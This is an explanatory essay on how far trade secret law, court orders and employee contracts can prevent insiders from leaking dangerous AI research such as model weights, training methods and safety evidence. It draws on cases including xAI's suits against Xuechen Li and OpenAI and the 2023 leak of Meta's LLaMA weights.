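# Can law stop insiders from disclosing dangerous AI research?

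## What AI companies keep secret and how it gets out

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, publish only part of their research. They keep the rest secret, mostly so that competitors cannot copy it, and protect it with passwords, locked rooms and the law. Employees sign confidentiality agreements. A company can sue someone who takes its secrets, and in serious cases prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. Some of what these companies keep secret is also dangerous AI research, meaning unpublished technical knowledge that could help others build or misuse a highly capable AI system. Companies protect this research with largely the same legal tools, but it is unclear whether tools made to protect profits will also contain dangerous knowledge.

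On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, called for an immediate upgrade of encryption because AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that put existing systems at risk. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The discoveries may be modest, since the NSA also said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Still, some employees presumably know the details, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that outsiders could steal code-breaking methods from the laboratories. Such a method is a dangerous result that AI helped to produce rather than a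 recipe for building AI, but keeping it secret poses much the same problem.

### The kinds of secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. RAND, a US research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights might be used without any of the usual safeguards, by people with no reputation or customers to lose. It also notes that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. A company can probably reduce the risk by keeping weights on a few secured servers and watching for large transfers.

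Source code and training methods are harder to confine. A training method is the full procedure for producing a model, including which data to use, in what order, and with what settings. It can take tens of thousands of lines of code to write down, so a person who wants all of it has to copy files. But engineers need those files for their daily work, so they are kept on many laptops and in shared documents.

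An algorithmic insight is an idea or method for training better models, and a person can take it out of the building just by remembering it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, is the most thorough treatment and draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists in AI and security. It found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

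These ideas are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of roughly 2.8 (2^(12/8)) in a year, so a developer who obtained a year's worth of other people's insights could, on average, get the same performance from about a third of the computing power. The gain also carries over to later models, whereas stolen weights give the thief a single model that becomes outdated.

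A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person can still sell it to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify techniques applied after the main training run as a possible exception. Many of these are cheap enough for a small team to use to strengthen a model that anyone can download, so for dangerous capabilities this may be the more worrying kind of leak.

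A company may also want to keep secret the mere fact that it has reached some capability. Rivals who learn this get no instructions, but they know that the capability is possible and roughly where to look. Such facts get out very easily. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper on code-breaking to the chat channel of about 20 cryptographers who were about to meet at MIT, and asked them to share it only with close collaborators, according to CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. Two weeks later people on social media were claiming that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an algorithm that protects much online banking. Two events fed the rumour, according to Soni and Jayaprakash's *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. An Anthropic engineer had drawn attention to a new group for reviewing cryptographic breakthroughs,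 and a workshop organiser had changed the title of a session on "the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The rumour was wrong about RSA, since the paper concerned a different family of algorithms, and independent cryptographers judged the attack even less practical than existing ones. But outsiders had correctly inferred from a changed line in a programme that Anthropic had found something, without anyone stealing a file.

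Internal evidence that a system is unsafe includes failed safety tests, incident reports and messages in which staff warn their managers. Leaking it hurts the company but often benefits the public, unlike leaking a model's weights. Some of this evidence can itself be dangerous, however. A test report showing that a model will help to design a weapon may also contain the exact questions that got it to do so, which others could reuse.

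### Who discloses, and to whom

A self-interested discloser acts for money, a job or a business of their own. xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, fit this description. In an August 2025 lawsuit, described in The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), the company claimed that Li sold company shares, copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day about $7 million in cash became available to him, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. It also claimed that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying. These are xAI's claims, not findings of a court.

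A principled discloser believes that disclosure is morally required. One example is an engineer who reports failed safety tests to a regulator. Someone who publishes a training method because they think no single company should control it is also acting on principle, but may do far more damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that specialists disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread, so sincere people can disagree about whether to disclose them.

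Some insiders disclose secrets by accident. Participants in the RAND workshop ranked leaks through people, as opposed to purely technical attacks, as their top concern, and that includes employees who say too much in casual conversation or in a conference talk. The law has less power over careless leaks because the threat of punishment works by influencing people's decisions, and a careless person may not notice making one. At most, the threat makes people more careful in general.

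Who receives a secret matters as much as why it was leaked. A competitor has every reason to keep the secret to itself. A foreign state may do the same, but it is largely beyond the courts' reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs, for the benefit of China. The court could punish the engineer, but not the Chinese government. A regulator can study a secret and keep it confidential. A journalist can report that a danger exists without printing the method, if the journalist can tell the two apart. Information released to the general public cannot be made secret again.

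The table sets out the usual combinations. Others occur, and one person can have several motives at once.

| What leaks | How it travels | Who is harmed if it spreads | Typical discloser and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies a large file | The company; the public, if the model is dangerous | Self-interested; foreign state or competitor |
| Source code and training methods | Someone copies files, or remembers parts | Mainly the company; the public, if they help to build dangerous systems | Self-interested; competitor or foreign state |
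| Algorithmic insight | In memory, in conversation, in a short note | The company; the public, if the idea makes dangerous capabilities cheap | Careless or self-interested; competitor |
| Bare fact that a capability exists | A remark, a rumour, an inference from small signs | The company's lead; the public, if it starts a race or a panic | Careless; journalist or whole public |
| Evidence that a system is unsafe | Copied documents or testimony | Mainly the company | Principled; regulator or journalist |

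Insiders are hard to guard against because they need access to do their jobs. RAND grades security on five levels, and level 3 is the lowest at which a system can probably withstand an insider or a criminal syndicate. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below that level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, technical barriers alone may not stop a determined employee, which makes it more important whether the law can.

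### What the law can do about a leak

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified information, which need not be a trade secret.

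Civil liability means the injured party can sue, and the loser may have to pay damages (money) or obey a court order. Criminal liability means the state can prosecute, and a person found guilty may be fined or imprisoned; the same act can lead to both kinds of liability. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. Statutes protect some whistleblowers from retaliation or liability, depending on what they report, to whom and why.

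The law can use these instruments to try to prevent a leak by ordering people not to disclose, deter it by threatening punishment, or compensate for it by making someone pay. A single lawsuit often pursues more than one of these aims. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over the alleged theft of plans for consumer devices. Apple wants damages for what has already happened and court orders barring the defendants from possessing or using its secrets, according to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit*. Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching* reports that the suit combines trade secret claims with claims for breach of contract. OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

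Compensation suits a dispute like this because Apple's alleged loss is financial, the main defendant is a large company that can pay, and the same court can reach both. If any of these conditions is missing, compensation is much less useful.

The first problem with seeking damages from an individual is ability to pay. In its complaint, xAI estimated that the documents would save competitors billions of dollars in research. Li's $7 million is less than one per cent of $1 billion. A court can order a person to pay more than they own, but they still won't have the money. The threat of larger damages also stops deterring someone who would already lose everything.

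If a leaked method helps someone build a weapon or disable a power grid, a trade secret case would not compensate the people who were hurt, because the company that owns the secret is the plaintiff and receives any damages. The victims would need their own claim, and would have to show that this leak, rather than some other source, made the attack possible. If they live in many countries, they would also need courts willing to hear their claims and able to reach the defendant.

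Some harms are also irreversible. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. If a working code-breaking method leaked, an upgrade would protect messages sent from then on, but the recorded ones could be read, and no payment could make them private again. Nor could a payment make model weights secret again once many people have copied them. The law can help with such leaks only by preventing or deterring them. Prevention requires the company to learn of the plan in time to reach a judge, which it often won't.

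### Commercial value and danger

The central difficulty is that trade secret law and confidentiality agreements are designed to protect commercial value, not to prevent danger. The two aims overlap, since a method for building a much more capable model is likely to be both lucrative and risky. But the definition of a trade secret does not mention danger, so the law also protects a great deal of harmless information. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that virtually any information can qualify if it is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret. His examples from AI include system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), business strategies, knowledge of what does not work, and the fact that a company is pursuing a capability.

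Dangerous information can have little commercial value. A company would not sell a set of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, and the prompts might matter little to a competitor. A lawyer could argue that keeping them secret has commercial value because it protects the product's reputation, but that is a weaker case than the one for a training method. An NDA may cover such information, but only against those who signed it.

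The mismatch is worst for evidence that a system is unsafe. Hattingh examined draft laws in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would have required AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The drafts let companies black out whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, and he notes that a testing procedure can qualify as one. A company could therefore lawfully withhold the information outsiders would need to judge the risk.

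A trade secret belongs to its owner, so an employee who publishes a dangerous method without the company's permission commits misappropriation. Trade secret law does not stop the company from publishing the method or licensing it to a careless customer. A government that wants to prevent that needs rules based on the danger of the information, such as classification or export controls.

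## What trade secret law can stop, before and after publication

When a company discovers that an employee has taken its secrets, it usually starts with a civil lawsuit. In the United States, it can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), state law, or both. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law whose definitions are much like the DTSA's, so federal and state claims tend to succeed or fail together. These laws work fairly well against a known person who still has the files and has not passed them on. They are much weaker against someone who carries an idea in memory, and they can do very little once the information has spread across the internet.

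### What the owner has to prove

The owner must begin by identifying the secret. A description like "our training technology" is too vague for a defendant to answer or a judge to write an order around. California requires owners to describe the secret with reasonable particularity before they can demand the other side's documents. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025) that the DTSA contains no such rule, so an owner who sues under federal law can refine the description as evidence comes in. Owners can file the details under seal so that the lawsuit doesn't make the secret public.

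AI developers may find even this step hard. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that they don't fully understand how their models work. A lab may know that a training recipe gives good results without knowing which settings produce them. It can claim the whole recipe as its secret, but it will struggle if a rival uses only part of it.

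A research result can qualify as a trade secret before any product uses it, because its economic value can be potential. Information that others could easily find out by lawful means doesn't qualify. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, though they need not be perfect. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li lists background checks, security training, disk encryption, software that watches for large transfers, and a confidentiality agreement that every employee signs. Most large AI companies could probably list similar measures.

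Misappropriation is usually the hardest part to prove, especially against someone who received the secret from another person. The recipient is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was a secret and that it had reached them improperly. The secret's owner can often prove from logs that an employee copied a file, but proving that a rival then used it is harder, because the owner can't see the rival's code and training records until a judge orders the rival to produce them.

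Judges sometimes infer from circumstantial evidence that a company used a trade secret. Tishler describes *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), in which a company founded by a former WeRide executive demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after another employee had left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction. Use is harder to infer with language models, because every leading company releases new capabilities every few months, so a sudden improvement rarely looks impossible to achieve independently.

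### What a court can order, and how quickly

| Remedy under the DTSA | What it does | How soon it can come |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure without notice | Officers take the devices or papers that hold the secret before the defendant knows about the case | Within days of the request; the court must hold a hearing within seven days of its order |
| Temporary restraining order | Bars the defendant from using, disclosing or destroying the material, and may require them to hand it over | Hours to days; if the judge has not heard the defendant, it lasts 14 days unless extended |
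| Preliminary injunction | Keeps such restrictions in force until the case ends | Usually weeks or months, after both sides have argued |
| Permanent injunction | Restricts the defendant after the owner has won | Often years |
| Damages | Cover the owner's loss plus any gain to the defendant not already counted, or else a reasonable royalty | Often years |
| Exemplary damages | Add up to twice the ordinary damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious | Together with the damages |

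Suppose a jury finds that an engineer's disclosure cost a company $10 million and earned the engineer another $5 million. Ordinary damages are then $15 million. If the engineer acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award as much as $30 million more, for a total of as much as $45 million, and can also make the engineer pay the company's legal fees. Lawyers speak of "treble" damages because the total can reach three times the ordinary damages, although the DTSA's multiplier for the additional award is two.

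Seizure is the most drastic of these remedies, and Congress confined it to extraordinary circumstances. The owner has to show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order, and would destroy or hide the material if warned. Courts have rarely allowed it. In an early case, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge sent marshals to seize contact lists from a former employee's computer, but only after the employee had ignored a restraining order and missed a hearing. Seizure also requires that someone know where the secret is, and officers can do little about a copy on a foreign server.

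Injunctions are more flexible. A judge can order someone to return files, delete copies or submit to an inspection. However, an injunction under the DTSA cannot stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. An injunction can sometimes also cover what someone has built with the files. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes a case in which the company Capconvert obtained a restraining order that covered AI agents trained on its information. Capconvert later asked the court to hold the defendants in contempt, arguing that they had kept using such agents after the order.

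### xAI v. Xuechen Li

xAI's suit against Li puts these remedies to work against an AI researcher who allegedly copied files. Most of the facts come from xAI's side. According to the company, the money from Li's share sales reached him on 23 and 25 July 2025, and he copied the files on 25 July, three days before he resigned. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned everything.

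xAI had software for detecting such transfers, but it discovered the copying only on 11 August, in a routine review of the logs. That was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li had left. It sent him a demand the same day. xAI claims that Li then admitted, in two meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to cover his tracks. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts, but xAI found that the passwords he supplied did not open the account that mattered most. It claims he had changed that password on the day of the demand, and that he said he could not remember the new one.

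xAI sued on 28 August, and Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order five days later, over a holiday weekend. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that some order would follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection, hand over his passwords, and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could not use or disclose any of it. Until xAI confirmed that it had deleted everything, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discuss the subject with their staff.

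This was nearly everything xAI had asked for. Judge Lin let Li buy new devices and open new accounts, provided he moved nothing onto them, and limited the inspection to accounts and devices he had created or used since joining xAI. She also allowed for his right not to incriminate himself, since the FBI was already investigating him for possible trade secret theft. According to Beck Reed Riden, Li said agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and had taken his phones and computers.

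The criminal investigation slowed the civil case. Li argued that listing his devices and accounts would amount to helping the prosecutors. On 9 September Judge Lin ruled that Li had to sit for questioning but could decline to answer individual questions, and let xAI seek evidence from other people in the meantime. The hearing on a preliminary injunction moved from 7 October to 2 December 2025. The accusations against Li still appear to be unproven, because in June 2026 Judge Lin was still referring to "alleged misappropriation" by xAI's former employees.

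The order probably did a lot to stop Li from using the files at a competitor. But it came 39 days after the alleged copying, and passing on a file takes only minutes. If Li had wanted to publish the files or sell them to a buyer abroad, he could have done so before the order. Courts can't shorten this delay, but companies can by watching their logs more closely, especially when someone is about to leave.

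### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired away eight of its employees as part of a scheme to get its secrets, and that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had improperly encouraged anyone to leave. Such suits have become common among AI companies. Apple brought claims against OpenAI in July 2026, and Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports on a dispute that began when a company interviewed and hired a rival's employee.

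Judge Lin, who also had this case, dismissed xAI's first attempt in February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees but had described no wrongdoing by OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. One allegation was that an engineer had sent source code to his own device soon after accepting OpenAI's job offer. She said that inferring from this that he had used the code at OpenAI was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", as quoted in Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

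xAI's success against Li had weakened its case here. As Tishler notes, Li never started work at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer, and the restraining order kept him from any role there. So xAI could not plausibly claim that he had put the files to use in OpenAI's products.

xAI tried again with a new theory about Li's job interview. It alleged that OpenAI had asked him to present a past project to engineers who worked on the same techniques, and that his slides covered xAI's training recipes and which of them had worked best. The opening slide bore the words "confidential material". On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin rejected this version too. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that asking is not the same as encouraging someone to reveal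 secrets.

She also found no good reason to think that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a secret. xAI had not filed the slides and did not claim that Li had displayed them. Even if he had, the engineers could have taken "confidential" to refer to his promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. By contrast, Genentech could point in another case to a report that was marked with its name and that the recipient had orders not to show to others. Li's refusal to answer questions under oath did not help xAI either, because it suggested at most that he had shared secrets, not that OpenAI had recognised them as secrets.

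Judge Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. On her reading of the DTSA, a company must do something to "acquire" a secret, and merely listening is not enough. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, and a higher court might disagree. OpenAI had invited Li and chosen the kind of talk he would give, which is not obviously passive. xAI also cited an appeals court that had defined "acquire" under Idaho law as coming into possession.

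The judge refused to let xAI amend its complaint again, because two attempts had failed and a third would be futile. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) calls this a dismissal "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot file the same claim again, though it can appeal. The judge held that xAI had not alleged enough to reach the stage where it could have demanded OpenAI's internal records, but she did not clear OpenAI of receiving secrets.

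This ruling matters for algorithmic insights because a candidate can easily let one slip in a job interview. A company that asks ordinary questions and hears a secret in the answer faces little legal risk, as long as it doesn't knowingly use or pass on what it heard. It may even be safer for the company not to ask whether something is confidential, because its liability depends on what it knows.

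### What the law leaves free

The Supreme Court held in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that trade secret law does not forbid people from discovering a secret by fair and honest means. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), these include independent discovery and reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made). A patent, by contrast, binds even someone who comes up with the same invention on their own.

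If a rival or a university group independently discovers a dangerous technique and publishes it, a company that found it earlier has no trade secret claim. This is a large gap in AI, where several laboratories work on the same problems and their staff read the same papers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper on how it was trained. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but not that anyone had stolen the method.

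The rules on reverse engineering are less clear for online services. A developer can send a model millions of questions, train a cheaper model on the answers, and argue that it was only studying a product on public sale. But a federal appeals court held in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) that a company might have used improper means when it sent a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court could treat mass questioning of a model the same way, particularly if the model's terms of use forbid it.

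Employees may also take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, even if they acquired them at the old employer's expense. An engineer who has learned to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips can do so for a competitor. The settings that one company found after months of trials are more likely to be trade secrets. Many cases fall between these two, and courts decide them one at a time.

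Trade secret law covers information that someone memorises as well as information they copy. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), former employees of an insurance agency had approached its clients, and one of them had relied partly on memory. The Washington Supreme Court saw no legal difference between a written list and a memorised one. The Ohio Supreme Court took the same view in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), where an employee had taken no documents but had contacted 15 clients he remembered. The DTSA also covers intangible information, however it is stored. So an engineer who memorises a training method and explains it to a competitor can be liable.

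Proving it is much harder. The client-list cases were easy because the clients could say who had called them. No one has a record of what a researcher remembers, and the researcher may not know whether an idea came from a former employer, a published paper or their own work. The order against Li has the same limit. It barred him from disclosing xAI's confidential knowledge in any form, but the ban on working for a competitor was to end once xAI had confirmed that the files were gone, even though he could still remember what he had learned.

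Some courts have dealt with secrets that a person remembers by temporarily barring the person from a new job. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a judge can do this if the new role is so similar to the old one that the person could hardly avoid relying on the former employer's secrets. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks left for a rival, and a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him from starting the job for about five months.

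California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which Beck Reed Riden discusses, a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not allow. The DTSA limits injunctions in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are in California, so many of the most valuable AI ideas are held in one of the states where courts do least to stop employees from taking them to a new employer. This is good for researchers, and perhaps for innovation, but it means that trade secret law is weakest at protecting what employees know in their heads, which is the easiest kind of secret to take.

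### When publication ends the secret

Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes public. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that public knowledge, or knowledge common in an industry, cannot be a trade secret. Information loses protection even if a thief made it public. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a former Scientologist had posted the church's confidential scriptures online, where they stayed available for about ten days. A federal judge held that they were no longer secret, so the Washington Post could not have stolen a trade secret by obtaining and quoting them.

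Posting a trade secret online does not always destroy it. In the second appeal of *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California appeals court explained in 2004 that a secret can survive if the posting was so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from the information did not learn of it. A company that finds its code on a little-visited page and gets it removed within hours can plausibly claim that the code is still secret, but probably not if several thousand people have downloaded it.

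The person who leaked the secret remains liable for destroying it, and a court may temporarily stop them from profiting from their head start. But people who come across the information afterwards may study it, use it and pass it on, because there is no longer a secret for them to misappropriate. Damages may make up for some of the company's commercial loss, but if the information is dangerous, the people the company needed to stop are now legally free to use it.

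### Why courts hesitate to silence third parties

Before a secret becomes widely known, a journalist or website owner often has it and is about to publish it. Under trade secret law, a person who discloses a secret knowing that it came from an insider who broke a duty of confidence commits misappropriation, even if they stole nothing themselves. But a court order not to publish is a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment.

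*Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999) shows how strong this presumption can be. Robert Lane ran a website about Ford and received internal documents from employees, including some about engine problems and future products. He knew the employees had promised Ford to keep such material confidential. A federal judge in Michigan accepted that Ford could probably show a violation of the state's trade secret law, but refused to bar Lane from publishing. She held that a commercial interest in secrecy could not justify a prior restraint. Ford could still seek damages from Lane, or pursue the employees if it could find them.

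The Bunner case went further in the owner's favour, at least for a time. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the system that scrambles films on DVDs. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, posted a program that could unscramble them, and others reposted it, including Andrew Bunner in California. The association sued in December, and in January 2000 a judge ordered Bunner and others to take the program down. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that such an order need not violate the First Amendment. It reasoned that the judge had aimed to protect property, not to suppress a viewpoint, and that the program's technical details contributed little to any public debate.

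But the state supreme court sent the case back, and in 2004 the appeals court struck down the order because the program had probably ceased to be secret before the judge issued it. Copies had appeared on websites in several countries, partly because opponents of the lawsuit deliberately spread them, so the lawsuit may have helped distribute the program.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned punishment after publication. An unknown person illegally recorded a telephone call between two union officials about a pay dispute, and a radio host who took no part in the recording played the tape on air. The US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the officials could not collect damages from the host, because the recording was truthful and concerned a public matter. The majority expressly left open whether the same would hold for trade secrets. Two of the six justices wrote separately to stress that the decision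 was narrow, in part because one official had talked about damaging people's homes.

It is hard to predict how these cases would apply to a newspaper that received dangerous AI research. A judge would probably refuse to suppress evidence that a company had ignored failed safety tests, because that is plainly a matter of public concern. The steps for building a more dangerous model look more like Bunner's program, and a court might uphold an order against printing them. But the company would have to defend that order as a protection of its property, since trade secret law offers no other ground. If it argued that the method threatened the public, it would also give the newspaper its best argument that the public ought to know. A government can rely on the danger itself, as the US government did in 1979 when it used atomic energy law to obtain an order against a magazine article about the hydrogen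 bomb.

Owners also struggle to identify leakers through third parties. In 2004 Apple sued unknown people who had leaked details of a planned product to websites, and sought the websites' sources. A California appeals court refused in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), partly because the state's protections for journalists covered the people who ran the sites. Owners may also be unable to sue a platform that merely hosts the material. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Its exception for intellectual property claims does not cover DTSA claims, because Congress provided that the DTSA is not an intellectual property law for this purpose. A federal court in Massachusetts threw out a DTSA claim over users' posts on that basis in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018).

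English courts are more willing to restrain a newspaper that knows it has confidential information. In the 1980s they barred several papers for long periods from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. But the House of Lords refused a permanent ban in 1988 because the book was by then on sale around the world. Stricter law can therefore delay the spread of information, but only while it is still confined to a few places.

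### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

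Meta responded by sending takedown requests to sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. It used copyright law because trade secret law has no similar takedown procedure. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains avoids liability for having hosted it. A takedown notice is much faster than a lawsuit because no judge has to approve it. But Meta's legal basis was uncertain, because copyright protects works by human authors, and it is doubtful whether numbers that a computer learned from data qualify.

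The notices worked on the sites that received them. GitHub, for example, took down a popular script for downloading the weights. But people didn't need the script to get the weights, which stayed available on BitTorrent. Within days of the leak, a programmer had released software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses.

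The episode is an imperfect test of the law because Meta had already planned to share the weights widely among researchers, so it had less reason to fight the leak than a company whose most dangerous model had leaked. Meta does not appear to have sued anyone, and it may never have learned who leaked the file. A company with more at stake could have immediately sought court orders against every host it could find. But it would still have faced an anonymous leaker and scattered copies, and people outside the United States could have ignored the orders.

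The licence did influence some people. In spring 2023, researchers at Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. To comply with Meta's terms, they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original elsewhere, although it was by then easy to find. Established companies probably also hesitated to build products on leaked weights. These researchers and companies had reputations to protect, and Meta could have found and sued them, but someone who wanted the model for fraud or worse could download it without telling anyone.

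## Confidentiality agreements, equity and other contract penalties

AI companies also bind their employees by contract. An engineer usually signs a confidentiality and invention agreement on joining and receives shares under an equity plan, and the company may ask the engineer to sign another agreement on leaving. These contracts can be very effective at keeping a known former employee quiet, but they do much less to stop the information from spreading because they bind only the people who signed them.

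### What a contract adds

A company suing for damages over a broken nondisclosure agreement (NDA) has to prove the agreement, the breach and the loss it suffered. It doesn't have to prove that the information was a trade secret, so an NDA can cover a report of failed safety tests even if no competitor would pay for it.

Courts normally make people who break a contract compensate the other side for its loss, rather than punish them, and that loss is often hard to prove. A company embarrassed by a leaked test report, for example, may be unable to show how much money it lost. It can avoid this problem by stating in the contract how much an employee must pay for a leak, or by making part of the employee's pay depend on silence.

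The contract can also send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually in a closed hearing. Courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and not for an ordinary mistake about the law.

Free speech objections carry less weight when the speaker promised to keep quiet. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a damages claim for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. Robert Lane, by contrast, had made no such promise to Ford before he published its documents.

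### The clauses one by one

An NDA applies when someone reveals information that the contract defines as confidential. Courts will award damages or order the person to stop, but they are reluctant to do either once the information is public. They may also strike down a definition that is too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an investment firm's agreement covered practically anything usable in its line of business. A California appeals court held the confidentiality terms void because they amounted to a ban on working in the field. Various statutes also void NDAs to the extent that they bar reports to the authorities. But *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) argues that US companies overuse NDAs and so deprive workers and the public of information they need.

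A non-disparagement clause bars criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Courts often enforce these clauses against people who accepted money to sign them. But the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer can break the law merely by offering ordinary workers a severance deal with a broad clause of this kind. The ruling does not protect supervisors, and a later board can reverse it. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, voids terms in exit agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but it gives little help to someone who thinks a laboratory is taking reckless but lawful risks.

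An invention assignment clause makes the employer the owner of what an employee invents. A researcher who finds a better training method at work therefore has no right to publish it. California courts won't enforce the clause for inventions that people make entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets. However, this exception doesn't cover inventions related to the employer's business, so a training method that an AI engineer devises at home probably still belongs to the laboratory. Employers have a weaker claim to what people invent after they leave. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court applied California law and struck down a clause covering the later inventions of a designer of surfing attractions.

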